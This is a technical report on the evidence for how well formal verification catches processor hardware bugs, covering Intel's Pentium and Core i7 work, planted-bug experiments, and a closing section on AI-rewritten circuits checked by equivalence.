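Errata alone also aren't enough to calculate an escape rate, because the documents that list them don't include the number of bugs the makers caught before release. If checks before release had caught 500 bugs in a processor with 37 errata, about 7% of the known bugs would have escaped. If they had caught 10,000, the share would be under 0.4%.

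Errata documents don't record which blocks had been property-checked, or with which properties and assumptions, and this is their most important omission for judging formal verification. Property checking rarely extends beyond single blocks, so bugs that need a combination of power changes, configuration writes and virtual machines may well have been in behaviour that no proof covered. This is an inference from the type of bug, and confirming it would take an account from the development team, like the one Kaivola and colleagues gave for the Core i7.

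## Intel's accounts of what formal verification found and missed

Some Intel engineers have reported which parts of the company's processors they formally verified, and what the proofs found. Intel's Pentium processor, released in 1993, had a bug that sometimes made it divide two numbers incorrectly. Intel made its first concerted attempt to formally verify floating-point circuits on a later design, the Pentium Pro, so the Pentium bug is not one that formal verification missed. The cost of the bug helps explain why Intel then invested so heavily in proofs.

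### The Pentium division bug

The Pentium divides much as people do on paper. At each step it chooses a digit of the quotient, subtracts that multiple of the divisor from the remainder, and shifts the result one place. It works in base 4, so each step yields two bits, and each digit is −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2. Shirriff (2024), in *Intel's $475 million error*, explains that negative digits let a later step correct a digit that was slightly too high. In base 10, for example, a 3 followed by a −1 means 30 − 1, or 29. Because the digit only has to be close, the Pentium can look it up in a table of 2,048 entries, using the first few bits of the remainder and the divisor.

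Five entries in the Pentium's division table contained 0 instead of 2. In *Anatomy of the Pentium Bug*, Pratt (2005) works through a limiting case with a divisor of 18/16 and a remainder of 3. The processor should subtract twice the divisor, which leaves 3/4, and then multiply by 4 to get 3 again. If the table supplies a 0, the processor subtracts nothing and gets 12. This is too large for the part of the register that holds it, so the processor reads it as −4, and later steps can't correct the error.

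The processor reaches these entries very rarely. *The Mathematics of the Pentium Division Bug* (Edelman, 1997) gives a new proof that a divisor can trigger the bug only if its bits in positions 5 to 10 are all 1. Pratt locates the divisors that can trigger it in five narrow ranges, which together contain about one divisor in 205. About one random division in 9 billion produces an error, so even a divisor in these ranges produces one with only about one dividend in 44 million.

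Real data are not random, so an error rate for random inputs can be a very poor guide to how often a bug will occur in a particular program. Intel estimated that an average user would encounter an error once every 27,000 years, while IBM, which had a competing processor, suggested that customers could encounter one every few days. Pratt started with the number 1, repeatedly applied random arithmetic operations to it and to the results, and got a division error every few minutes. When he divided small integers after subtracting a millionth from them, about one division in 400 had a relative error of at least one in a million. Still, Shirriff mostly agrees with Intel that few users would ever have been affected, and he knows of only one person who noticed the bug in actual use.

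The mathematician Thomas Nicely found wrong results in his research on prime numbers in October 1994. Intel's own tests had revealed the Pentium's division bug in May, and the company had quietly corrected the design. It couldn't repair the chips it had already sold with a microcode update, because the Pentium's microcode was permanent. Programmers found a software workaround, which detects divisors that could trigger the bug and multiplies both numbers by a constant before dividing. But customers wanted correct processors, and in December Intel agreed to replace all the flawed ones. *Chips with Confidence* (O'Leary, 2016) gives the resulting charge against earnings as $475 million. It also cites a 2003 analysis that put the cost of a similar bug reaching customers at $12 billion, because Intel by then sold many more processors.

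### What could have caught it

Intel attributed the missing entries to an error in a script that copied the table into the chip's logic. But Shirriff, who examined the circuit under a microscope, thinks the program that generated the table contained a mathematical mistake. He found 16 missing entries, of which 11 had no effect. The missing entries lie along a boundary that someone appears to have calculated incorrectly. Pratt had also suspected this boundary.

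An equivalence check between the intended table and the chip's logic would have found the bug if Intel's explanation is right. But if Shirriff is right, the intended table was wrong and the check would have passed. Engineers would then have needed to prove that the circuit divides correctly, using the mathematical definition of division as the specification.

Robert Colwell, an architect of the Pentium Pro, gives a third explanation. In his account, engineers shrank the table shortly before release, and testers relied on a faulty proof that the change was safe. Shirriff doubts this account because it says the Pentium inherited its table from the Intel 486, which divided by a different method and had no such table. He also notes that the circuit had eight unused rows, which anyone trying to save space would have removed first.

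Whatever the cause, Pratt argues that targeted tests are likely to miss this kind of mistake, because engineers who believe an entry is unreachable will not write a test for it. He also argues that a proof checked by hand can do harm, because it makes a machine-checked proof seem unnecessary. Intel corrected the table by filling every unused entry in that part of it with 2, which avoided having to determine which entries the processor could reach. The change also simplified the logic by about a third.

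### From research project to production

Intel began funding academic work on formal methods in 1990 and set up its own research group in early 1995. According to O'Leary, the group checked properties of blocks in the Pentium Pro's floating-point unit in 1995 and 1996. In 1997, a bug was discovered in the processor's FIST instruction, which converts a floating-point number to an integer and stores it. Intel then verified the complete floating-point unit in 1997 and 1998, using a machine-checked argument that the proofs of its parts fitted together.

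Given the timing, the FIST bug may have escaped a partial proof, but O'Leary doesn't say whether any of the earlier properties covered the instruction. If none did, the bug was in logic that the proof didn't cover. Either way, the episode is a good reason not to call a unit "formally verified" when engineers have proved only some properties of some of its blocks.

Kaivola and colleagues describe the formal verification of the Pentium Pro as essentially a one-off research project. The Pentium 4 was the first processor whose product team did this work itself.

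### Bugs found before tape-out in the Pentium 4

The Pentium 4 team recorded 7,855 bugs in the RTL before tape-out, three and a half times as many as for the Pentium Pro if Intel's "350%" means the ratio, or four and a half times if it means the increase. Bentley breaks them down by the method that found them:

| Method | Bugs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation of large parts of the processor | 3,411 | 43% |
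| Simulation of the full chip | 2,398 | 31% |
| Code inspection | 1,554 | 20% |
| Formal verification, equivalence checking and minor categories | 492 | 6% |

Property checking accounted for just over 100 of the 492. By tape-out, the team had more than 10,000 proofs, mostly of the floating-point units and the logic that decodes instructions. It chose these areas because bugs in them had escaped into released processors before.

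The team judged that no other check before silicon would have found about 20 of the bugs, though nobody withheld the proofs to test this. Those 20 are one in 400 of all recorded bugs. The proofs covered only part of the design and ran alongside simulation, so the small share doesn't show that they were ineffective. Kaivola and colleagues explain that when engineers add proofs to thorough simulation, simulation finds most of the bugs and gets most of the credit. The remaining bugs are in extreme corners of the design, so formal verification finds only a few of them, and only when engineers do a lot of it.

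One of these bugs was in floating-point addition. For one combination of operands, the 72-bit adder signalled a carry that had not occurred. Another bug was in multiplication, and testing was almost certain to miss it.

### A multiplication bug that random tests would miss

The exact product of two numbers can have twice as many digits as either of them, so a processor has to discard the lower digits and round. Correct rounding depends on whether any of the discarded digits is nonzero. The processor records this in the sticky bit, which should be 1 if any of the discarded bits is 1. For example, a decimal calculator that keeps three digits and rounds up should turn 1.23000001 into 1.24, but if it fails to detect the final 1, it will return 1.23.

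The Pentium 4 made an error of this kind when a program had selected rounding up. Bentley gives the form of the operands that triggered it, ignoring their exponents:

A = X × 2^(i+15) + 2^i

B = Y × 2^(j+15) + 2^j

Here X and Y can be any whole numbers that fit, and i + j must equal 54. In binary, each operand therefore ends in a single 1 with at least 14 zeros in front of it and only zeros after it. Multiplying them gives

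A × B = XY × 2^84 + (X + Y) × 2^69 + 2^54.

The first two terms don't affect bits below position 69, so the lowest 69 bits of the product contain only one 1, in position 54. The operands are up to 68 bits long, and if the processor discards roughly the lower half of the product, the sticky bit depends entirely on that 1. Bentley doesn't describe the faulty circuit, but the error would be explained if the circuit failed to detect that 1.

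He puts the probability of triggering the bug with random operands at about 1 in 5 × 10^20. A finished processor that tried a new random pair every cycle at 1 GHz would take about 16,000 years on average to find it. With random operands, the bug is more than 50 billion times rarer than the division bug. A test writer might have tried numbers with long runs of zeros, but would also have had to choose the right positions and rounding mode. A proof covers all of these cases without anyone having to think of them.

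Bentley believed that either arithmetic bug could easily have escaped the tests on silicon too, and that Intel could then have faced another recall. That may overstate the danger of the multiplication bug, since most programs use the default mode, which rounds to the nearest value. But Pratt's results for the division bug are a reason not to rely on the probability of an error with random operands.

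When the team reran the proofs on the next version of the Pentium 4, it found a complex floating-point bug. By contrast, a large set of old tests from earlier processors found nothing significant when the team ran it late in the first Pentium 4 project.

### Where the Pentium 4 bugs came from

The part of the processor that handles memory was the largest source of hardware bugs, as it had been on the Pentium Pro, and accounted for around 25% of the total. Intel concentrated its proofs on arithmetic instead, which was sensible because arithmetic has clear specifications and a history of costly bugs that reached silicon. The success of the proofs is therefore little evidence of how they would have performed where bugs were most common.

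Bentley also reports a study of how the bugs arose. Simple slips such as typing errors accounted for 12.7%, and special cases that the designer had implemented incorrectly for 8%. A proof against a correct specification is well suited to finding both. Miscommunication accounted for 11.4%, errors in the definition of the processor's internal organisation for 9.3%, poor documentation for 4.4%, and features defined late for 2.8%. In these last four categories, about 28% of the total, the engineers who write the properties may easily have the same wrong information as the designers. Another 2.8% of the bugs were faults in RTL assertions.

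Intel caught these bugs before tape-out, so the mix of bugs that escaped may be different. Bentley gives no count of bugs found in silicon, either for the whole processor or for the formally verified parts, so his account doesn't show what the proofs missed.

### Replacing simulation on the Core i7

Intel extended the proofs to almost all of the arithmetic in the Core 2's execution cluster, the part of the processor that carries out microinstructions. On the Core i7, it made formal verification the main pre-silicon check for the whole cluster. Five to eight people worked on this at a time, for a total of about twenty person-years. Kaivola and colleagues consider this comparable to the effort for a simulation team, or slightly more.

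The decision came partway through the project, after engineers had used simulation extensively to check basic functions. They did a moderate amount of testing with difficult inputs, then dropped coverage-driven random simulation. They still used simulation as a temporary substitute where proofs were late, and full-chip tests still exercised the cluster.

The main technique was symbolic simulation. An ordinary simulator sets each input to 0 or 1, whereas a symbolic simulator can set it to a variable and work out a formula for each output. For a circuit that adds two bits p and q, the formulas should be "p and q" for the carry and "p or q, but not both" for the sum. If the simulator produces these formulas, one run has checked all four input combinations. The method also covers every combination of two long operands, if the formulas fit in the computer's memory.

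Engineers have to divide proofs about multiplication into stages. O'Leary illustrates this with a circuit that calculates A × B + C. The circuit splits B into pieces, multiplies A by each piece, adds the results with the right weights, and then adds C. Engineers check each stage separately with symbolic simulation. They then use an interactive theorem prover, a program that checks each step of a mathematical argument, to prove that the stages together give A × B + C. Using the prover prevents gaps that a person can leave when joining proofs by hand.

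Each proof about a microinstruction relied on assumptions about signals inside the cluster and at its boundary. The engineers proved the internal assumptions by showing that a set of about 800 conditions held after start-up and that every clock cycle preserved them. The set was large because the Core i7 saves power by stopping the clocks of idle circuits, so conditions that would otherwise pass automatically from one register to the next needed separate proofs. The engineers checked the boundary assumptions only with checkers that ran during full-chip simulation, which is weaker evidence than a proof.

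The design kept changing, so the team reran a selection of proofs every night and all of them every week. The nightly runs found most of the design errors. The team finished all the proofs about calculations and control logic by tape-out, but finished most of the proofs about registers that hold the cluster's internal state between tape-out and production.

### Three bugs that reached silicon

Kaivola and colleagues list three bugs that the effort missed and that Intel had to fix before production.

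One bug occurred when the processor passed the result of an MMX instruction, which operates on several integers at once, directly to an instruction that stores a floating-point number. If the bits matched the pattern for negative infinity, the cluster incorrectly signalled an event, a condition that needs special handling. The proof of the store instruction appeared complete, but it accepted any value for the event signal because the formal specification had left that signal as a don't-care in this situation.

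Another bug involved the two threads that each core can run at once. Each thread has a bit that indicates whether it is running 64-bit code, and the processor broadcasts changes to this bit. If both threads changed their bits at the same moment, the cluster stored one thread's value for both. For example, if thread 0 switched to 64-bit code just as thread 1 switched to 32-bit code, the cluster could record both as 64-bit. Simulation could expose the bug only if the two threads broadcast different values at the same moment. The engineers had not yet formally verified this logic at tape-out.

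The remaining bug made the processor report the wrong type of fault. A 64-bit address has to be in one of two permitted ranges, and an access that runs past the edge of a range causes a fault. For certain accesses to the tables that describe memory segments, the cluster reported a general protection fault instead of a stack-segment fault. The cluster followed its protocol with the memory cluster, so the error was in the protocol.

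### Two bugs that full-chip tests caught

Full-chip simulation found two more bugs before tape-out that the proofs had missed. In one, the processor set a flag indicating that it had rounded a result when the result was exact but too small for the normal number format. This happened only for some such results. The proof missed this bug because the RTL and the formal specification both contained material from an earlier project and lacked the same intended change.

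In the other, reading certain built-in constants corrupted the result of the next floating-point comparison. The engineers had not yet done the proof that would have revealed this interference.

Kaivola and colleagues attribute three of the five misses, including the protocol bug, to incorrect formal specifications and the other two to unfinished work. They think automatically comparing the formal specifications with the reference model used in simulation would probably have caught at least two of the three specification errors. None of the five came from a false assumption or a difference between the silicon and the model. One reason may be that checkers tested the assumptions in simulation.

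The team concluded that none of the escaped bugs resulted from a failure in its method. That is a fair description of the mathematics, but a verification gate also has to account for how people apply the method, including wrong specifications and unfinished proofs.

### How much the Core i7 result proves

The three bugs were the fewest to reach silicon from any cluster of the processor. A cluster typically has a few hundred thousand lines of RTL, so three bugs would be roughly one per 100,000 lines. The result is some of the best published evidence that formal verification can replace most simulation of a large block, partly because the team explains its failures in unusual detail.

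But the comparison with other clusters is weak. Kaivola and colleagues don't give the other clusters' sizes, how many bugs each contained at the start, or how many escaped from each. The memory cluster would probably have had more escapes in any case, since it had been the largest source of hardware bugs on the two earlier processors. A better comparison would be with a similar processor whose execution cluster Intel had checked mainly by simulation, but the team doesn't provide one.

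The count is also small enough for luck to matter. If bugs escape independently and at random, a count of three is compatible with a long-run average of anywhere from 0.6 to 8.8 per project. The count also includes only the bugs that Intel had to fix before production. Intel could have left minor ones in place, as it often does. The account appeared while the Core i7 was still Intel's flagship processor, so it can't include bugs that users found later.

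The execution cluster was an especially favourable case. Most of its units are self-contained pipelines, which suit symbolic simulation. The engineers could base many of the specifications on the architecture manuals, and the model left out memory and caches. The team also had Intel's ten years of experience with similar circuits and could reuse proofs from earlier processors. Even so, it was still working out how to verify the control logic during the project, and both of the bugs due to unfinished work came from this part of the effort. A team that is new to formal verification, or is verifying a block with no clear specification, should not expect the same result.

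The engineers who did the proofs also wrote the account, so they had an interest in showing that their approach worked. They are still cautious, and describe the choice between proofs and simulation as a question of risk tolerance, because proofs can cover every case but a project that relies on them has more unknowns.

### Later work at Intel and AMD

Intel continued with this approach. *Symbolic trajectory evaluation* (Gupta and Ghughal, 2012) describes its use on a completely redesigned floating-point unit for graphics. According to Seger, by 2015 Intel routinely verified all 3,000-plus microinstructions in the execution cluster, including control logic and the circuits that stop idle clocks. This should leave fewer proofs unfinished, a problem that caused two of the five misses on the Core i7. Bar Kama and Kaivola (2021) used symbolic simulation to look for data leaks in the same cluster.

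Specifications remained difficult to write outside arithmetic. Seger lists the difficulty of accurately capturing the behaviour of control logic as one of the main weaknesses of formal verification. O'Leary notes that engineers describe most non-arithmetic functions in ordinary language, tables and diagrams, and that the effort of modelling a block's surroundings limits the use of formal methods. In *Theorem Proving in Intel Hardware Design*, O'Leary (2009) also wrote that processors with many cores and a lot of firmware were much harder to verify than the processors of ten years earlier.

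AMD also verified the floating-point units of a series of commercial processors. Russinoff's *Formal Verification of Floating-Point RTL at AMD Using the ACL2 Theorem Prover* describes a program that translates the RTL into the language of a theorem prover. The prover then checks the translation against a specification that includes the international standard for floating-point arithmetic. O'Leary mentions similar work at IBM and the processor maker Centaur.

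These accounts show how widely chipmakers have used proofs for arithmetic. But neither Seger nor O'Leary counts the bugs that later escaped from the verified blocks, so it is hard to tell whether three escapes from a cluster is typical.

### Proofs after a bug has escaped

Intel has also used formal tools to investigate bugs that had already reached silicon. *Never too late with Formal*, by Jain, Gupta and colleagues, describes two such cases in control logic. The paper doesn't say that Intel had formally verified either block before tape-out, and it notes that engineers usually don't apply formal verification to such large blocks at that stage. The cases show what property checking can find in this kind of logic, but they can't be counted as bugs that formal verification missed.

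One bug was in a scheduler that routes data packets and has about 4 million gates. Under certain conditions, one transaction overwrote the parameters of another. The engineers limited the search to about 1.5 million gates, wrote a property about the order of transactions, and reproduced the bug in four weeks. The tool also found four other ways for the design to fail, which a fix for only the observed failure would leave in place. The engineers then used the same setup to compare two possible corrections.

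The other bug was in a bridge that carries requests to read and write registers. A write request consists of a header, which identifies the type of message, followed by the data. If the data looked like the header of a response, the bridge could send a false response ahead of the real one. The engineers' property specified no particular data and required only that the bridge send no response when none was due. The tool found the data values that broke this rule. It also found four variants of the bug that nobody had yet seen in silicon. When Intel reused the set-up on its next two projects, it found eight new bugs before tape-out.

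To make these searches manageable, the engineers fixed the values of the scheduler's configuration registers and disabled the bridge's power-saving modes. That is reasonable for reproducing a known failure that doesn't depend on those settings, but a proof meant to clear a block for tape-out would have to lift these restrictions, because many published errata involve configuration or power changes.

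## Experiments with planted bugs and re-checks of finished designs

Errata lists and development teams' accounts don't show what share of all bugs a check misses, but an experimenter can plant bugs in a design and count how many the check finds. Another approach is to take a design that has passed its checks and search it again by a different method. The total number of bugs is then unknown, but any that turn up are naturally occurring bugs that the earlier checks missed.

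### A chip with 31 known bugs

In the Hack@DAC contest, teams search a chip design for planted security bugs. In *HardFails*, Dessouky, Gens and colleagues (2019) describe the 2018 contest and their own attempt to find the same bugs with commercial formal tools. The design was PULPissimo, an open-source chip with one small RISC-V processor, memory, peripherals and a debug unit that lets engineers inspect and control the processor. RISC-V is an instruction set that anyone may implement without a licence.

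The researchers, three of whom worked at Intel, planted 21 bugs. They modelled most on published vulnerabilities and the others on bugs that security engineers had caught before manufacture. The contestants found ten more that were already in PULPissimo, for a total of 31.

Seven of the 54 teams came from industry. The teams had two months to work remotely on a simpler chip, but the final on PULPissimo lasted only eight hours. All the teams read the code by hand, and some also ran simulations. One team tried an open-source formal tool and reported little success.

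In their own attempt, Dessouky and colleagues used JasperGold, which they call the de facto standard formal platform in industry, for property checking and path verification. They already knew where each bug was and what it did. Property checking found 15 of the 31 bugs, or 48%. Path verification, which checks whether data can travel from one signal to another where it should not appear, found six of those 15 and no others.

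| | Contest teams found it | Contest teams missed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal tools found it | 8 | 7 | 15 |
| Formal tools missed it | 11 | 5 | 16 |
| Total | 19 | 12 | 31 |

The teams found 61% of the bugs, and the two approaches together found 26, or 84%. If the misses of one approach had nothing to do with those of the other, both would have missed about six bugs (31 × 16/31 × 12/31). They actually missed five, so each approach was a useful backup for the other. (The paper also credits one team with two bugs that its results table marks as missed. Counting them would raise the teams' total to 21 but leave the five unchanged.)

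One of the seven bugs that only the formal tools found was in the debug unit, which compared only 31 of a password's 32 bits and so accepted exactly one wrong password. A random wrong password has a chance of about 1 in 4.3 billion of exposing the bug. A tester who changed each bit of the correct password in turn would find it in at most 32 tests, but would have to think of doing so. A property checker needs only the requirement that the unit reject every wrong password.

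The contestants, however, noticed that another debug interface had no password and that the designers had written a fixed password into the code. Both flaws are easy to recognise when reading the code with security in mind.

### Why the formal tools missed 16 bugs

Dessouky and colleagues could write properties for only 17 of the 31 bugs. The tools found 15 of those 17, so 14 of the 16 missed bugs had no property to check. The researchers conclude that the main challenge is to identify security requirements and express them in a form the tools can handle.

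They also describe four technical limits:

- A bug may involve many modules, and the number of possible states grows too fast for the tool. When the researchers tried to load the whole chip, the tool ran out of memory and crashed.
- Standard tools track where data goes, but not how the number of clock cycles depends on the data.
- They model registers well but not caches, which keep copies of recently used data.
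- They analyse the hardware without its firmware. For example, one planted bug put an encryption key in unprotected memory. The firmware determines which addresses are protected, so the RTL alone can't show whether the key is safe.

Their detailed results point more to missing properties than to design size as the reason bugs escape. The tools found 12 of the 16 bugs whose analysis required more than one module, but only three of the 15 that required a single module. They also found the bug with the most states to search, about 2 × 10^96. Size could still be a problem in practice, because the researchers knew which modules each bug involved and could leave out the rest. An engineer on a real project has to guess and may leave out the module that matters.

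The evidence on timing and caches comes from Ariane, a larger RISC-V processor in which the researchers found two natural bugs. Ariane takes a different number of cycles to reject a memory access depending on why the access is invalid, which can reveal information to software. It also keeps data in its cache that it fetched while running at a higher privilege level. Analysing the first bug would require at least seven modules, and the second at least eight. *HardFails* says that simple properties can't directly express the timing requirement. An earlier version of the work, *When a Patch is Not Enough* (Dessouky, Gens and colleagues, 2018), said that suitable assertions could capture it, but that the difficulty was proving them. The obstacle therefore seems to be the effort and the available tools rather than a limit on what logic can express.

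The researchers point out that the 48% is a best case in one respect, because knowing the bugs in advance removed the risk of writing a property that fails to detect them. Engineers who had to anticipate the requirements would probably have found fewer bugs, but a team with more experience of security properties might have found more. One of the missed bugs was a cryptographic output that the chip did not erase on reset, and "after a reset, this output is zero" looks like an ordinary assertion. The figure therefore measures what one team could express with one set of tools, not how much property checking can detect in principle.

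### How planted bugs differ from natural ones

The ten natural bugs in PULPissimo are on the list only because contestants found them, so including them favors the teams. Nobody knows how many others they overlooked. The 21 planted bugs allow a fairer comparison. The teams found ten of them (48%) and the formal tools found nine (43%), so the two approaches did about equally well.

The detection rate also depends on the mix of bugs, which the experimenters choose. The PULPissimo list contains many faults in password checks, address ranges and access rights because the researchers wanted to cover the chip's security-critical parts. They had added some of those parts themselves, including a cryptographic unit. Planting many bugs close together can also distort the results. Dessouky and colleagues think the other bugs in the password checker helped hide one that no team found.

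Planted bugs are still useful for comparing methods on the same design. *Security Properties for Open-Source Hardware Designs* (2024) cites the chips from the Hack@DAC contests of 2018, 2019 and 2021. In *Fuzzing Hardware Like Software* (2022), Trippel, Shin and colleagues put bugs from the contest and one real bug into five blocks of OpenTitan. They report detecting implanted bugs with less than ten hours of fuzzing, a form of testing that repeatedly changes its inputs to reach new behaviour. But a method that does well on a public list of bugs may have been developed with that list in mind. *An Investigation of Hardware Security Bug Characteristics in Open-Source Projects* (2024) avoids this problem by studying bugs that occurred naturally.

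### A property that applies to any processor

If missing properties are the main obstacle, a property that engineers don't have to rewrite for each design would help. Symbolic QED (quick error detection) uses one such property, that a processor should get the same results when it runs the same instructions twice. *Logic Bug Detection and Localization Using Symbolic Quick Error Detection* (Singh, Lin and colleagues, 2017) explains the method and tests it on 92 bug scenarios.

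The method divides the registers and the memory into two halves that start with equal contents. With 32 registers, R0 to R15 could belong to the original instructions and R16 to R31 to the duplicates. If an original instruction adds R2 and R3 and puts the sum in R1, its duplicate adds R18 and R19 and puts the sum in R17. Once both sequences have finished, the following must hold:

R0 = R16 ∧ R1 = R17 ∧ … ∧ R15 = R31

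A bounded model checker then searches for a sequence of instructions that violates this property. It tries shorter sequences first, so any counterexample it finds is as short as possible. Like the random test that exposed Reptar, the method needs no specification of the correct result but misses any bug that affects both copies equally, such as an adder whose result is always one too high.

Singh and colleagues used the OpenSPARC T2, an open-source design with eight processor cores and 500 million transistors. They based their bug scenarios on bugs in commercial chips that had taken days or weeks to track down. In one, two writes to neighbouring parts of a cache within two cycles delayed the next message to that cache by five cycles. During that delay, another core could change a value, and the first core would then read the old one. In the commercial chip, this caused a deadlock millions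 of cycles later. Symbolic QED took two and a half hours to find a three-instruction sequence that exposed the bug.

The tool detected all 92 bugs:

| Location of the planted bug | Instructions in the counterexample | Run time in minutes (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Processor core | 3 | 22–90 (46) |
| Caches, memory controllers and connections | 3–4 | 78–188 (164) |
| Power management | 5 | 205–333 (266) |

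The perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers invented the method and set up the scenarios so that a few instructions were enough to trigger each bug. For 80 of the 92 bugs, they set the time limits in the trigger conditions to two clock cycles. Random tests rarely meet such a tight condition, but bounded model checking works best when the trigger is short. A sequence of five instructions triggered the 12 power-management bugs. The researchers acknowledge that the method may miss bugs that need a very long sequence of events, and suggest looking for those on the manufactured samples.

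The complete chip was also too large for the tool to load, so Singh and colleagues removed components until the design fitted, and ran nine reduced versions in parallel. The largest had two cores and two of the eight cache banks. Each planted bug was present in every copy of its component, so removing some copies did not remove the bug. A bug that requires three cores to interact would not appear in any of the reduced versions.

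To address the problem of long sequences, *Effective Pre-Silicon Verification of Processor Cores by Breaking the Bounds* (2021) describes a version that can start the search from many possible processor states instead of one fixed state. Additional circuits in the model exclude starting states that would cause false alarms. This version can detect some bugs that the earlier one could not, so the earlier 100% result depended on the choice of bugs.

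Comparing a verification method with the checks a chipmaker already uses is more informative than scoring it on planted bugs. *Symbolic QED Pre-silicon Verification for Automotive Microcontroller Cores* (2019), an industrial case study carried out with the chipmaker Infineon, compares the bugs found by Symbolic QED with those found by industrial verification. It also considers manual effort and computing time, which matter as much as the detection rate when a team decides which checks to require.

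### Data leaks in circuits with functional proofs

Intel's engineers found a different kind of gap in the execution cluster of a Core processor. Functional proofs of this cluster had been routine for many years, but they did not require the result of a microinstruction to depend only on the data it is supposed to process. *Hardware Security Leak Detection by Symbolic Simulation* (Bar Kama and Kaivola, 2021) added that requirement.

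For many microinstructions, the specification defines every bit of the result, so a passing functional proof already guarantees that no other data can influence it. But some results include don't-care bits, and the proof can pass even if those bits contain data left behind by an earlier operation. A don't-care case also hid one of the bugs that reached Core i7 silicon, though there the specification was wrong. Here the functional specification was acceptable, but it didn't cover secrecy.

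Bar Kama and Kaivola illustrate the problem with a simplified circuit that handles 16-bit and 8-bit operations. To save power, it stops the clock for the upper eight bits during an 8-bit operation. Suppose a 16-bit operation leaves the hexadecimal value 21 in the upper half, and the next operation is an 8-bit one with the result B3. The circuit may then output 21B3. The B3 is correct, and the functional check ignores the 21, which is left over from the previous operation. If that operation was handling secret data, the output leaks part of it.

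Symbolic simulation can reveal this without a specification of the correct result, because the formula for each output bit contains the names of the bits it depends on. For the 8-bit operation, these should all be names of its inputs. A name from an earlier moment or an unrelated signal is suspicious, and so is an unknown value. Ordinary SystemVerilog assertions can't express this requirement because they check the values of signals, not the names in a formula.

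The cluster had over 5,000 microinstructions, and the engineers examined the roughly 2,000 that write data to the main result buses. The specification fully defined the results of 89.4% of those. Another 8.4% had undefined bits, but Bar Kama and Kaivola showed that these microinstructions carried only the expected data. The remaining 2.2%, or about 44 microinstructions, failed the check.

A failure could be a false alarm, because the simulation included some internal states that could never occur in the chip. The engineers checked each failure by tracing the suspicious data to its source. They found several previously unknown ways for data to leak and reproduced the bugs in ordinary simulation. Finding the first real bug took less than a month, and the whole effort took about two months. The team already had specifications and automated simulations for every microinstruction, and a company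 without them would need much longer.

The engineers had to run the check with the power-saving features switched on. Early in a project, Intel's formal model lets the clocks run freely, which simplifies the proofs. In that model, new data replaces the old in every cycle, so the leaks disappear. A proof there would have passed for a reason that doesn't apply to the chip.

Intel dealt with the leaks during the design project, so they did not become vulnerabilities in the final product. The functional proofs had missed them, and Bar Kama and Kaivola say that no other method had detected them either. Bar Kama and Kaivola developed the technique, but they had little reason to invent flaws in their own company's processor. Their check didn't cover the bypass network, which passes results directly from one operation to the next, so the 97.8% of microinstructions that passed could still have leaks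 there.

### Two RISC-V processors under new proofs

In *Formal verification of low-power RISC-V processors*, Darbari re-checked zeroriscy, a small processor that its designers had already verified and taped out. He also checked ibex, a successor still under development. He used ready-made properties that his company, Axiomise, sells. Most state what one instruction should do according to the RISC-V manual, for example that a "branch if equal" instruction jumps to the right address if two registers are equal.

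He also applied properties that don't depend on the instruction set. One group required that every single-bit signal never stop changing between 0 and 1, since a stuck signal can indicate a deadlock. On zeroriscy, 77 of these 134 properties failed, mostly because of the debug unit. The designers already knew the unit had problems and did not investigate the failures.

A check on load instructions, which read data from memory, also failed on zeroriscy. The cause was code for an additional kind of load that isn't part of RISC-V. Darbari says this code can make standard loads return the wrong data if both kinds are in progress at the same time. The property he published applies to both kinds, so its failure doesn't by itself prove that standard loads go wrong. The designers removed the code from ibex after he reported it.

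On ibex, Darbari began by assuming that no debug request would arrive. All the instruction properties then passed, three-quarters of them in about seven minutes and the slowest 15% in 12 to 24 hours. When he removed the assumption, about 57 properties failed, almost all because the current instruction did not complete correctly if a debug request arrived while the processor's controller was in its decoding state. The older zeroriscy had logic to handle this case, but ibex did not.

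Darbari's assumption was sensible because he knew the older processor's debug unit was faulty. But an engineer who stopped after proving the properties under that assumption would have had a complete set of proofs for a processor that might mishandle nearly every instruction. The 57 failures also show why nobody should count failed properties as bugs, since Darbari was not sure whether the designers intended the behaviour. If the processor is supposed to abandon the instruction and repeat it after the debugging session, the properties need an exception and the design may be correct.

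The designers disputed another of his findings. While zeroriscy waited for permission to use the memory, the address and data in its request could change. Darbari first considered this a functional bug, but the designers replied that they had left out some registers to save area. He found that the changes didn't affect any instruction, though he still thought they wasted power.

Darbari argues that simulation would be very unlikely to find the ibex fault, but he doesn't report trying it. He also doesn't say whether the earlier verification of zeroriscy included formal methods. The zeroriscy bugs escaped whatever checks the designers used, and ibex had not yet reached tape-out.

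### Missing properties and limited capacity

Of these studies, only Intel's clearly shows a fault that survived completed formal proofs of the same circuit. The bugs planted in PULPissimo and the OpenSPARC T2 had not been through earlier verification. Those experiments measure what a method can find under favourable conditions, not how many bugs remain after a project has used it.

Limited capacity and missing properties also need different remedies. Better solvers and more memory would let engineers analyse more of the OpenSPARC T2 at once, and might expose bugs in the interaction of several cores. They would not have exposed Intel's leaks, because the functional proofs had already covered the relevant operations and passed. To find those leaks, someone first had to decide that leftover data was unacceptable.

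General properties reduce how much engineers have to think of, but each one misses some bugs. An adder that is always wrong by one passes the duplicate-instruction check, and it passes Intel's leak check because its result depends only on the right inputs. Darbari's instruction properties would catch that bug, but they would accept leftover data in bits that the instruction manual leaves undefined, which the leak check detects. Neither the instruction properties nor the leak check would detect an encryption key that the firmware has put in the wrong part of memory, because the hardware handles the key correctly.

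## AI-generated designs that have been through these checks

All the evidence so far comes from designs that people wrote. AI systems have since written or rewritten hardware that passed its makers' checks, and some of it is now in silicon. How far a passed check can be trusted depends on the task. If an AI rewrites part of a working circuit, the old circuit can serve as the reference for an equivalence check, so nobody has to write down what the circuit should do. If an AI creates a new design from a written specification, a person or another model also has to write the properties or tests, and these can be wrong or incomplete.

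### Rewriting a circuit that already works

AlphaEvolve is a system from Google DeepMind in which language models propose changes to a program and an evolutionary search builds on the ones that score well. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that AlphaEvolve had removed unnecessary bits from the RTL of an already heavily optimised arithmetic circuit for matrix multiplication. Google integrated the change into an upcoming version of its AI processor, the TPU.

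A smaller example shows why such a change is easy to check. Suppose a circuit adds three 4-bit numbers and stores the sum in 8 bits. The sum is at most 3 × 15 = 45, which fits in 6 bits, so two bits are unnecessary. An equivalence checker can confirm that the 6-bit version gives the same sum for all 4,096 input combinations, and it would reject a 5-bit version, which fails for sums above 31. But if an engineer tells the checker to assume that no input exceeds 10, the sum is at most 30 and the 5-bit version passes. That version will give wrong results if the rest of the chip sends larger numbers that push the sum above 31.

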